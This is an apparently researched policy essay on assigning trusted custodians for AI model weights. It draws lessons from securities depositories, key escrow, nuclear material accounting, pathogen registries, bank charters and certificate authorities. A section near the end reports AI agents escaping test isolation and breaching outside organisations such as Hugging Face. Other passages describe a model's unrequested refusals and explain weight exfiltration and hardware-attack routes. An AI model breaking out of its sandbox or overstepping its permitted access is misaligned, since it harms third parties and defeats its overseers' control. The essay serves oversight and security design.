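If a company's register shows a million shares in Cede's name, and DTC's books credit 600,000 to one broker, 300,000 to another and 100,001 to a third, there is an error of one share. DTC and the agents who keep the registers compare their totals daily. To hide a shortfall, DTC would have to falsify its own books and get the agent to falsify the register, whereas the Bank of Amsterdam's depositors had no second register to compare with the bank's books.

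DTC does not trade shares for its own profit. Under American commercial law, it does not own the property it holds for its users, and its ordinary creditors cannot take that property. Brokers must keep customers' fully paid shares separate from their own. If a member fails to pay, DTC can draw on that member's collateral, but only when its rules allow. The banks and brokers that use the depository own its parent company, so they would bear the cost if it lost their property. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Reserve and New York's banking regulator all supervise it.

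User ownership works well here partly because the users are on opposite sides of each trade. The buyer's broker wants the shares delivered and the seller's broker wants them counted correctly, so neither gains from careless record-keeping.

The daily comparison covers only the top layer of the system, so DTC's totals can be right even when the brokers' records below them count the same share twice. After the food company Dole went private in 2013, shareholders in a lawsuit over the price filed apparently valid claims for about 49 million shares, although only about 37 million were eligible. The judge traced the excess partly to short sales, in which a broker lends a share that someone else then buys, leaving two investors who both think they own it.

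The depository also benefits from the fact that share certificates can be replaced. When Hurricane Sandy flooded its vault in 2012 and soaked more than a million certificates, the owners did not lose their investments, because the registers still showed who owned what. If a certificate is stolen, the company can cancel it and issue another, which is not possible with a stolen copy of a model.

### Keys held by third parties

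Governments tried a different kind of depository in the 1990s, when they worried that strong encryption would stop them from reading criminals' messages. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Every chip had its own secret key, and the government would keep a copy in escrow, an arrangement in which a third party holds something and releases it only under agreed conditions.

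The designers split each key into two parts, one held by the standards institute NIST and the other by an office of the Treasury. Either part alone revealed nothing about the key. An investigator with legal authority had to get both, so a corrupt official at one agency could not listen to anyone's calls. This was safer than keeping whole keys in one place. But both agencies belonged to the same executive branch as the investigators, and few people outside the government wanted the chip.

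In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around the escrow. Each message carried a block of data that let investigators identify the chip, and the receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit code. The code had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took Blaze's equipment about 42 minutes on average. The user could then send strongly encrypted messages that the escrowed key could not open. Even if the agencies had safeguarded every key perfectly, they could not have certified that people were using those keys.

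The United States then turned towards private key holders, and in March 1997 Britain's Department of Trade and Industry proposed to license them. Any firm offering encryption services to the public would need a licence and would have to hand over keys when served with a warrant. A new government abandoned compulsory licensing after objections from industry and privacy groups, and the Electronic Communications Act 2000 barred ministers from using it to impose key escrow.

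Hal Abelson and ten other cryptographers and computer scientists made the best-known technical case against these plans in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997). They argued that a store of many people's keys would be an unusually valuable target, because a thief could use it to read all of those people's traffic. It would also give dishonest employees a new way to sell secrets. Governments wanted quick access at any hour, which left little time to check whether a request was genuine. Nobody had built such a system at the necessary scale, which meant thousands of key holders and police agencies and many millions of keys.

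The authors accepted that a business might want a spare key to its stored files in case an employee lost the original. It had no such reason to keep keys to its telephone calls, because it could repeat a failed call. Customers were therefore taking a risk mainly for the government's benefit.

Part of this critique is less worrying for AI, because a depository for the most advanced models would hold dozens of files, have a few authorised users and seldom need to release anything within hours. But each file would be worth far more than a typical encryption key, and a depository holding several companies' models would be a more attractive target than any one of those companies. The extra copy adds risk, so escrow has to provide something that the developer's own backups don't.

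### AI developers and their hosts

An AI developer holds its model, uses it and usually produces most of the evidence about how safely it does both. Forbidding the developer to use its own model would remove the reason for building it. Of these jobs, certifying safety is the one a government could most easily give to somebody else.

Cloud companies are closer to a grain warehouse that also trades in grain. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host other developers' models while training their own. A host could in principle copy a competitor's weights, learn from its customers' traffic, or give its own models first claim on scarce chips. Nobody has publicly shown that a cloud company has copied a customer's model, and one caught doing so would probably lose a lot of business. But customers rely mostly on contracts and the host's own records to know whether it has happened.

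The export-control episode of June 2026 showed how a holder's roles can conflict. Amazon hosted Anthropic's models, had invested in the company and sold competing models when it told officials about the weakness in Fable 5. It had a reason to keep quiet because of its investment, but as a competitor it also had a reason to report the weakness. The finding may have been sound, but officials would have had less reason to question it if it had come from a firm with no stake in either company.

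Confidential computing lets a firm run a model on its own machines without being able to read the weights. The processor keeps the program and its data encrypted in memory. It also produces a signed statement of what software it has loaded, which the developer checks before sending the decryption key. Nvidia has offered this since the H100. However, the protection is vulnerable to someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with less than $1,000 of equipment attached to the memory connection could extract secrets from protected Intel and AMD processors, and could use those secrets to undermine Nvidia's protection too. The firm hosting the model is well placed to attach such equipment because it owns the building.

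### Proposals to separate the jobs for AI

Detailed proposals to put the weights of current models in escrow are rare. Forethought's plan for an international AGI project comes close, since the member countries would divide control of the weights among themselves. They could encrypt the weights and split the key, as the Clipper designers split theirs. This would protect a stored model far better than one in daily use, because a model has to be decrypted to run, unlike a share certificate, which is useful while it sits in a vault. Once the members combine their parts of the key, whoever operates the machines may be able to copy the model, unless the hardware prevents it.

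In *Policy Approaches*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, lists another option, licences for firms that are granted access to model weights. That would let the government choose who holds a model, but it would not stop a licensed firm from both using the weights and reporting on its own conduct.

Commercial software escrow is a more modest precedent. A customer that depends on a program can pay a third party to keep the source code and release it if the supplier goes out of business. The same contract could cover an AI model used by a hospital or an army. The release condition is clear and rarely met, so the copy can stay offline. But the file may not help much if the customer has nobody who can maintain the model or nowhere to run it.

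Accident investigators may not need a second copy of the model. When a developer releases a model, it could promise to keep the weights and register a cryptographic fingerprint of them with a third party. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After an accident, investigators could ask the developer for the model and check that it matched the fingerprint. The third party would store only the code, which would be useless to a thief. An auditor would have to confirm at the start that the fingerprint belonged to the model actually in service, since the developer could otherwise register and keep a different file.

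For compute, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud providers act as intermediaries between developers and regulators, checking customers' identities, keeping records and reporting very large training runs. This uses information the providers already collect, but the large ones would be reporting on their competitors. A government could instead require the biggest training runs to be hosted by a firm that builds no advanced models of its own. That would exclude the companies with the most chips from hosting, and a developer that owned its data centres would have to let another firm run them.

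Developers could own such a host jointly, as banks and brokers own the securities depository. But the host would be less reliable than the depository, because developers are not on opposite sides of each transaction.

They would all gain from lenient checks on training runs, so the government would need its own people on the board or in the building.

### What a custodian could check

A host can estimate the size of a training run from its billing records, without reading the customer's data. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice:

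10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10²⁵ operations

ControlAI would require a training licence at that point. The host would know that the customer had enough computing power for such a run, but not whether the customer had used it to train one large model or to serve millions of users. A customer could also divide the work between hosts, so someone would have to add up the hosts' reports.

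Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests a way to check what chips have been used to train. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they were working on. Inspectors would later collect the records from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training history that accounted for them. Inspectors could rerun short stretches of the training to check that history. The method needs trustworthy logging on the chips and a good register of who owns them, neither of which exists at the necessary scale.

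A custodian can check more cheaply that a stored model is still there. It divides the file into blocks, asks for a random selection and compares them with codes made when the developer deposited the file. If a fraction *f* of the blocks is missing or damaged, the chance that *c* random requests find at least one bad block is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᶜ

If 1% of a file's blocks were missing, 460 random requests would reveal the damage about 99% of the time, however large the file. Random requests also avoid the mistake made in Chicago and New Jersey, because the holder cannot know which blocks to prepare.

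A thief who copied the whole file, though, would leave all 460 answers correct.

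## Proving that nothing dangerous has been lost

Stealing uranium leaves less of it behind, so a company can look for theft by measuring what remains. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses private holders of nuclear material in the United States, bases its accounting rules on this. With some exceptions, such as reactors, it applies the strictest rules to companies working with at least five kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or two kilograms of plutonium.

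### The inventory difference

The NRC defines its main measure in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*:

inventory difference = beginning inventory + additions − removals − ending inventory

The first three terms give the amount the books say should be there. The last is the amount staff find when they measure it. Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of uranium-235, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. The books say 520 kg, but staff measure 519.1 kg:

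500 + 300 − 280 − 519.1 = 0.9 kg

Someone may have stolen the 0.9 kg. But scales and laboratory tests are imperfect, and uranium sticks to pipes and filters. The company therefore estimates the standard error of the inventory difference, which is roughly the size of gap that measurement error alone would typically produce. If the four quantities have independent errors of 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.13 kg, the standard error is

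√(0.15² + 0.12² + 0.10² + 0.13²) ≈ 0.25 kg

Part 74 of the NRC's rules (*Nuclear material control and accounting for strategic special nuclear material*, Code of Federal Regulations) requires the company to investigate and report a difference that exceeds both three standard errors and 300 grams of uranium-235 (200 grams for plutonium). Three standard errors come to 0.75 kg here, so the company must investigate. If it had measured less carefully and its standard error were 0.4 kg, the threshold would be 1.2 kg, and it would not have to investigate the same missing uranium.

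To stop companies from benefiting from poor measurement, the NRC also requires a standard error below 0.1% of the active inventory. The active inventory is the sum of the four quantities, excluding any material that appears twice based on a single measurement, such as a sealed container that stays in the vault throughout. If 200 kg stayed sealed in the vault in this example, the active inventory would be about 1,200 kg and the limit would be 1.2 kg.

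That limit grows with the size of the plant. With an active inventory of 5,000 kg, the standard error could be almost 5 kg, and nearly 15 kg could go missing without crossing the threshold. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the test catches a loss equal to the threshold of three standard errors only half the time. A loss has to reach about 4.6 standard errors to have a 95% chance of being caught.

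Companies take a full inventory only every six months and have 45 days to work out the result, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires faster checks in between. For uranium in a form that someone could use directly in a bomb and hide on their body, a company must have a 95% chance of detecting, within three working days, the sudden loss of five kilograms from a process. It must also check random samples of sealed items often enough to have a 99% chance of noticing if five kilograms are gone. If a process alarm suggests a sudden loss of more than five kilograms, the company must stop the related work, with a short grace period for continuous processes, and phone the NRC within 24 hours.

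The NRC doesn't assume that the company's staff are honest. The people who keep the accounts must be independent of production. The checks must be able to expose false records made by any one employee, or by an accounting employee working with someone who has duties in both accounting and security.

### The missing uranium at Apollo

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), was more trusting. It leased highly enriched uranium to the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), which made reactor fuel in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Mattson recounts in *The NUMEC Affair*, a collection of declassified documents, that a routine inventory in early 1965 revealed a shortage. In November the AEC sent its own accounting experts to supervise another count.

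They found that 178 kg of uranium-235 had gone missing since the plant opened. Known kinds of processing loss explained about 84 kg, which left 93.8 kg unexplained. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that 25 kg might be enough for a bomb, and the unexplained amount was nearly four times that.

AEC staff told the commissioners in February 1966 that the accounting system was "based upon a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility" and might not reveal a deliberate diversion. NUMEC had to pay for the material it lost, which gave it a reason to avoid waste, and it eventually settled for $929,000. But the price was a poor deterrent to theft. The AEC valued 61 kg lost on one contract at $736,600, or about $12,000 a kilogram. A government that wanted 25 kg for a bomb could have covered NUMEC's payment for about $300,000.

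Many people came to suspect that the uranium had gone to Israel. NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, strongly supported Israel and had business there. Four Israelis linked to their country's intelligence services visited the plant in September 1968. In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that one night in 1965 he had seen armed strangers loading what looked like canisters of the uranium onto a truck. The most important evidence is a reported CIA discovery of highly enriched uranium near Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona. According to Mattson, this uranium had been enriched to 97.7%, a level that only one American plant produced, and that plant supplied NUMEC.

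Mattson, who has written a book on the case, calls the evidence of a diversion strong "but not incontrovertible". The former employee spoke 15 years after the event, and the Israeli visit took place three years after the shortage came to light. The CIA still withholds the records behind the Dimona finding, so outsiders must rely on what a few officials said about it. Shapiro denied that anyone had diverted uranium, and prosecutors never charged him.

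There is also evidence of carelessness. In September 1966 the Press (1966), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that 100 kg of uranium had been lost as buried scrap, as dust on filters and down the drains. By the end of that year NUMEC's recorded losses had risen to about 260 kg, even though the AEC had been watching it closely, so the plant had probably been losing a good deal before the scrutiny began. Thomas (2017) reports an estimate that the Army Corps of Engineers uncovered about 30 kg of highly enriched uranium when it dug up part of NUMEC's waste dump in 2011, as much as it had expected to find in the whole dump. But some of this may belong to the 84 kg that the AEC had already attributed to known losses, so the find may reduce the unexplained amount by less than 30 kg.

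Investigators might have settled the case if they had started earlier and shared what they knew. The AEC's figure covered about eight years of work, so nobody could say when the uranium had disappeared. FBI agents interviewed Shapiro in June 1966 about his foreign ties but didn't ask about the missing material. In 1977 the CIA still had not told the FBI everything it knew. Congress's auditors reviewed the case the next year and found that no investigation had produced a definite answer. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010) concluded that the auditors' report only highlighted the mystery. The NRC later told the FBI that 337 kg would remain unaccounted for once the plant had been dismantled.

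### What changed after Apollo

At first the AEC resisted detailed rules. In February 1966 its general manager, Hollingsworth, told Congress's atomic energy committee that the agency was not considering precise inventory and record-keeping requirements, because what suited one plant would not suit another. The agency would consider minimum standards and let each company design its own system. Congress had already voted in 1964 to let private companies own such material, so the government was about to depend even more on their records.

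The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, convened an outside panel that August to review its safeguards (Lumb, *AEC Safeguards Committee Activities*, 1967). In 1969 the AEC asked for the power to fine licensees and for heavier criminal penalties for diverting nuclear material (U.S. Congress, *AEC Omnibus Legislation-1969*, 1969). Congress granted the power to fine that December. Much of today's system of rapid checks and alarms dates from 1987, more than twenty years after the first shortage at Apollo. The NUMEC case was one reason for the changes, and growing fear of terrorism in the 1970s was another.

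Under today's rules the AEC would have had several chances to notice the problem while the evidence was still recent. A modern NUMEC would have to explain each large inventory difference within months, and could not simply pay for the missing uranium. Investigators still could not have determined from the accounts whether a given kilogram had gone to Israel or down a drain, but they would have had far less missing uranium to explain, over a much shorter period.

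### Dangerous pathogens

Germs are harder to account for because they grow. A researcher could take a tiny sample from a vial of anthrax bacteria, leave the vial in place and culture the sample elsewhere, and a count of the vials would still be correct.

The Federal Select Agent Program, which the US health and agriculture departments run together, therefore pays more attention to people and places. It covers pathogens and toxins such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. Before a laboratory can hold any of them, it must register and list the agents, the rooms, the work and everyone who will have access. Officials inspect the site before they issue a certificate, which the laboratory normally has to renew every three years. The FBI checks each person's records every three years for legal bars such as a serious criminal conviction.

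The Federal Select Agent Program reports that it had 230 registered organisations at the end of 2024, about 39 of them commercial companies, and 8,902 people with access. The FBI's checks that year identified 18 people whom the law barred from access. Four appealed and none succeeded. Officials carried out 196 inspections and approved 231 transfers in advance, as required. In 2025 they issued 164 final inspection reports in an average of 19 business days, against a target of 30.

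Anyone who finds that an agent is missing must report it immediately, even if it turns up later. In 2024 the programme received no reports of theft, nine of losses and 273 of releases, a category that includes needle pricks and spills. One of the nine losses was recovered. The other eight were record-keeping errors, for instance when staff had used or destroyed a sample without updating the inventory. Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the releases, often after handling a patient's sample without knowing what it contained. None of the releases made anyone ill.

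This is a good record, but it is better evidence about accidents than about theft, because a laboratory would not notice a careful theft and so would not report it. A records check also reveals little about someone with a clean record. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist authorised to work with anthrax bacteria, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

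### Chips and copied weights

AI chips are easier to account for than uranium powder. They have serial numbers and don't stick to pipes, so they can be counted without measurement error, and one missing chip is a real discrepancy. An inspector can also check a random sample of them, as a custodian checks blocks of a stored file. If 750 chips were missing from a data centre of 100,000, about 610 random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

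Model weights break the formula altogether. Suppose a developer starts the month with three authorised copies of a model, makes one more, deletes one and ends with three:

3 + 1 − 1 − 3 = 0

If someone copies the weights during the month, the formula still gives 0. It works for uranium because matter is conserved, but a file can be copied without anything going missing. A list of authorised copies is still useful because each copy has to be guarded, but even a perfect list isn't evidence that nobody has made an unauthorised one.

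One idea in the NRC's rules does carry over to model weights, which is to raise an alarm at signs of material flowing where none should. A developer can watch for the same thing by recording everyone who opens the weights, requiring two people to approve access, and limiting how fast data can leave the machines.

Limiting outbound bandwidth is useful because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could move it in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. At 10 megabits a second, it would take more than nine days, which gives security staff time to notice.

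A limit on the volume of data leaving a network works much better on machines that only store or train a model than on those that serve customers. A busy service that produced a million tokens (fragments of words) a second, at about four bytes each, would send out 32 megabits a second in ordinary output, or a terabyte in about three days. The developer of such a service therefore also needs to check what is leaving. A compressed copy of the model would be smaller and leave faster. Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying out a copy on a drive.

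If the people who handle the weights can also edit the access records, those records have the same weakness as Chicago's grain receipts. The remedy is the one the NRC uses, which is to have someone else keep the records.

A holder can also stage thefts to see whether its alarms work. If it staged 59 and caught every one, it could be 95% confident of catching at least 95% of thefts like those. That is about the standard the NRC sets for sudden losses. But the result applies only to the kinds of theft it staged, and a foreign intelligence service may try something the testers never thought of.

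### RAND's security levels

The five-level scale that Belfield cited comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). It defines each level by the attacker a company should probably be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | A cybercrime syndicate or an insider | $1 million |
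| 4 | A leading state's hackers in a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

A government choosing trusted holders would presumably want the fourth or fifth level for its most dangerous models, because other states are the most likely to want those models.

By Belfield's account, no developer had reached even RAND's third security level in 2024. Developers have improved since then, though they rarely say by how much. Anthropic gave one of the clearer accounts in May 2025, when it announced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outgoing data. It said these were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. It also excluded the most sophisticated insiders, which leaves it somewhat short of RAND's third level. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as revised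 in 2025, recommends the third level for models that greatly speed up AI research and the fourth for models that could take over that research. These recommendations don't establish what Google has achieved.

No leading developer is known to have published an outside assessment in 2026 that places it on RAND's scale, though officials may have seen more in private. The public evidence gives little reason to think that any of these developers could keep its weights from a determined major power.

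RAND's security levels may also be getting harder to reach. RAND defined them partly by what an attacker could do with a given budget, and models such as Mythos can find software flaws that used to require a skilled team. A criminal with $10,000 and a good model may now be more dangerous than RAND assumed in 2024. Defenders have the same tools, and get the best ones first if the government's partner lists work as intended, so it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

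### Control of the model itself

Developers learned in 2026 that a company can keep a model's weights secure and still lose control of what the model does. Uranium doesn't pose this problem because it stays where people put it.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during an internal test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. In September another OpenAI agent reached an outside service during training. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other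 work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

These were tests, and most of the details come from the companies, which deserve some credit for publishing them. Nobody has reported that any weights left the developers' machines. A security assessment that covered only the weights might therefore have found nothing wrong at either company.

The timing is the most worrying part for a government that relies on private holders. In July, Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. A duty to report within 24 hours, like the NRC's, would not have helped, because OpenAI did not yet know it had anything to report. Hugging Face was well placed to detect an intrusion, but a small hospital or water company might have taken much longer.

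The nuclear rules guard against one dishonest employee, or two working together. A developer whose AI agents can cooperate by the hundred needs alarms that don't depend on any of those agents and are run by people outside the team training or testing the model. It could test those alarms much as it tests its protection of the weights, by staging attempts to reach a decoy system outside the permitted area and recording how many its staff catch and how quickly.

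## Withdrawing a designation

A government that catches a holder breaking the rules can withdraw the holder's designation. The threat of withdrawal can also deter violations, but only if the designation is worth a lot and the holder believes the government would carry it out.

### Charter value

Gary Becker and George Stigler worked out the basic idea in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), where they asked how to stop police officers and inspectors from taking bribes. They proposed paying officials more than they could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal would cost them more than a bribe was worth. The less likely an official was to get caught, the higher the extra pay had to be. They also suggested a pension that officials would forfeit if dismissed, so that those close to retirement would have a reason to stay honest.

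For a firm, charter value does the job of the extra pay. It is the present value of the future profits the firm would lose if the government withdrew its designation. If the profit is the same every year,

V = profit / (r + f)

Here *r* is the discount rate, the yearly return the firm could earn on its money elsewhere, and *f* is the yearly chance that the government withdraws the designation no matter how well the firm behaves. Only profit that depends on the designation counts, so a cloud company that could rent the same chips to other customers would lose less than its accounts suggest.

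Suppose a breach of the rules would be worth G to the firm. The threat of withdrawal deters it if

(chance of detection) × (chance of withdrawal once detected) × V > G

A hypothetical firm makes $2 billion a year from its designation and has a discount rate of 10%. It could gain $3 billion by breaking the rules, but would have a 50% chance of getting caught.

| Yearly chance of arbitrary withdrawal | Charter value | Chance of withdrawal once detected | Expected loss | Deters the $3 billion breach? |
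|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 billion | 20% | $2 billion | No |
| 0 | $20 billion | 50% | $5 billion | Yes |
| 10% | $10 billion | 50% | $2.5 billion | No |

In the last row, the government punishes real breaches as often as in the second row, but it also removes one innocent holder in ten every year. That halves what an honest firm can expect to keep, so cheating is again more profitable than complying. With a 50% chance of withdrawal after detection, deterrence fails once *f* passes about 6.7%, or one arbitrary withdrawal per holder every 15 years.

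Michael Keeley, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, tested the idea on banks in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990). Deposit insurance lets a bank gamble with money that the insurer must repay if the gamble fails. Keeley argued that few American banks had taken advantage of this before the 1980s because limits on competition had made their charters too valuable to risk, and that charters lost value as states let in more competitors. He found that large banking companies with higher stock market values relative to their assets kept more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought them safer.

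This is decent evidence, though good managers could make a bank both valuable and safe. Keeley partly dealt with that problem by linking the fall in value to changes in state law, which no single bank's managers controlled.

Charter value deters a firm only while it expects a profitable future. In the 1980s, many insolvent American savings and loan associations made riskier loans because their owners had little left to lose. An AI developer with huge computing bills and shrinking sales could be in the same position. Another developer might expect a forbidden training run to put it permanently ahead of its rivals. In that case, the gain from the breach, G, could exceed any plausible charter value, V, and the government would have to make the breach physically difficult.

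### Holders the government could not remove

The threat of withdrawing even a very valuable designation may deter little if the government cannot manage without the holder. Parliament, for example, kept renewing the East India Company's charter partly because it had no other administration ready for India.

In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital against bonds that a "nationally recognized" rating agency had graded as safe. It gave that status to Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, without publishing criteria for others to meet. Regulators then wrote the agencies' grades into many other rules, so large investors often could not buy an ungraded bond. In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), the law professor Frank Partnoy argued that issuers paid mainly for the regulatory benefits of a high grade, and much less for the information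 in it.

The issuers chose and paid the agencies that graded their securities. According to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by the commission Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, Moody's gave its top grade to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. It eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that got the top grade that year.

Congress gave the SEC power to suspend or revoke an agency's status in 2006, but the SEC never revoked the status of any of the big three. If it had done so in 2008, banks and funds would have had to reclassify enormous holdings during a panic. In 2013 the SEC did bar Egan-Jones, a small competitor, for 18 months from issuing official ratings of governments and asset-backed securities, because of misstatements in the firm's application. Congress told regulators in 2010 to take the ratings out of their rules, but investors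 and private contracts still use them, and the big three still account for more than 90% of ratings.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders and guarantee securities backed by those loans. Both have federal charters and private shareholders. Their charters exempted them from state and local income taxes and allowed the Treasury to lend each one up to $2.25 billion. The government did not guarantee their debts, but investors expected a rescue and lent to them at low interest rates.

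Keeley's argument suggests that such valuable charters should have made the companies careful. But only Congress could revoke the charters, and the two companies spent more than $164 million on lobbying between 1999 and 2008, according to the inquiry commission. Investigators found serious accounting violations at Freddie in 2003 and at Fannie in 2004, but both companies paid fines and continued operating. By the end of 2007 they had about $1 of capital for every $75 of mortgages they owned or guaranteed.

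By 2008 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of mortgages, about half the American total. That September their regulator put both into conservatorship, taking over the powers of their boards. The government replaced both chief executives, and the Treasury took the right to buy nearly 80% of the common shares for almost nothing. Taxpayers put in about $190 billion, although the Treasury has since received more than that in dividends.

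The rescue punished managers and shareholders while keeping mortgages available, so a government can remove the people in charge without stopping the service. But the government had no way to replace the companies themselves, and both were still in conservatorship more than 15 years later.

### Certificate authorities

Browser makers have stopped trusting several certificate authorities, one of them very large, without interrupting the service those companies provided. A certificate authority is a company that signs digital certificates for websites, which show a visitor's browser that a bank's site, for example, really belongs to the bank. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each decide which authorities their software will trust. If they drop one, visitors to its customers' sites see a security warning, so the authority soon has no customers.

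In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and signed more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found that someone had used the Google certificate against about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but did not tell the browser makers. They learned of it in late August, after an Iranian user asked on a help forum about a warning in Chrome, which Google had programmed to accept only certain authorities for its own sites.

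The browser makers dropped DigiNotar within days, and it went bankrupt in September. DigiNotar was a small authority with many competitors, but the Dutch government used it for official websites and had no replacements ready. At the government's request, Microsoft delayed the removal in the Netherlands to give officials time to find them.

Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. An authority submits each new certificate to a log, and anyone can search the logs for certificates in their name. Each log's operator regularly publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of all the entries, so outsiders can tell if the operator later deletes one. Since 2018 Chrome has required new certificates to appear in these logs.

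The logs helped expose Symantec, which had issued more than 30% of valid certificates in 2015. That year Google caught it issuing certificates for Google's own sites without permission. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, found more unauthorised certificates in the logs. Google concluded that Symantec had supervised its partners badly and improperly issued at least 30,000 certificates, though Symantec put the number at 127.

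Google withdrew trust from Symantec's older website certificates in April 2018 and from the rest that October, because withdrawing it all at once would have put browser warnings on a huge number of honest websites. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor, which replaced customers' certificates. Websites kept working because their owners had more than a year's warning and could get certificates from several other suppliers.

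In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust that autumn. No attack was known, but Entrust had broken rules for years and had not kept its promises to improve. Existing certificates stayed valid until they expired. Removing a certificate authority had come to cause little enough disruption that Google could do it in response to persistent carelessness. Entrust later sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

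Google also runs a certificate authority, so it was judging its competitors. But its evidence was public, and Mozilla reached similar decisions about Symantec and Entrust.

AI holders would be harder to remove than certificate authorities. A website owner can replace a certificate in minutes, but a hospital that changes its AI model has to test the new one on its own work. A developer that loses its designation also still has the weights and could misuse them, while a certificate authority has nothing left to misuse once browsers stop trusting it.

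### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, named Anthropic a "supply chain risk". This label is the opposite of a trusted designation, because it bars a named company from work that others may do. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

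The department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always forbidden the department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

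On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would name it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March.

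The department's technical case came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government later produced no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on military systems. It argued instead that the company might alter future models before delivery, in ways that testers would struggle to find.

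That worry is more reasonable, because a commander has good reason to avoid a system that might stop cooperating during a battle. A developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks, and nobody can test every situation that might trigger a refusal. Claude had already refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned the model's use in a military operation.

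Anthropic answered that the department tested each new model and decided when to install it. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and the company had worked to fix the problem. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the military operation. He had also offered to help the department switch suppliers.

Officials' conduct makes it hard to believe they thought Anthropic was a saboteur. On 4 March, a day after the formal decision, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". In April, White House officials were discussing collaboration on Mythos.

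### Two courts

Hegseth had acted under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. With advance notice, Anthropic could have corrected the mistaken belief that it could switch Claude off. Lin also ruled that the statute before her covered sabotage by an "adversary", a term that did not describe Anthropic. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding military contractors to do any business with the company.

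In September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other action by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the department had skipped the advance notice the law required, but that the court called this a harmless error.

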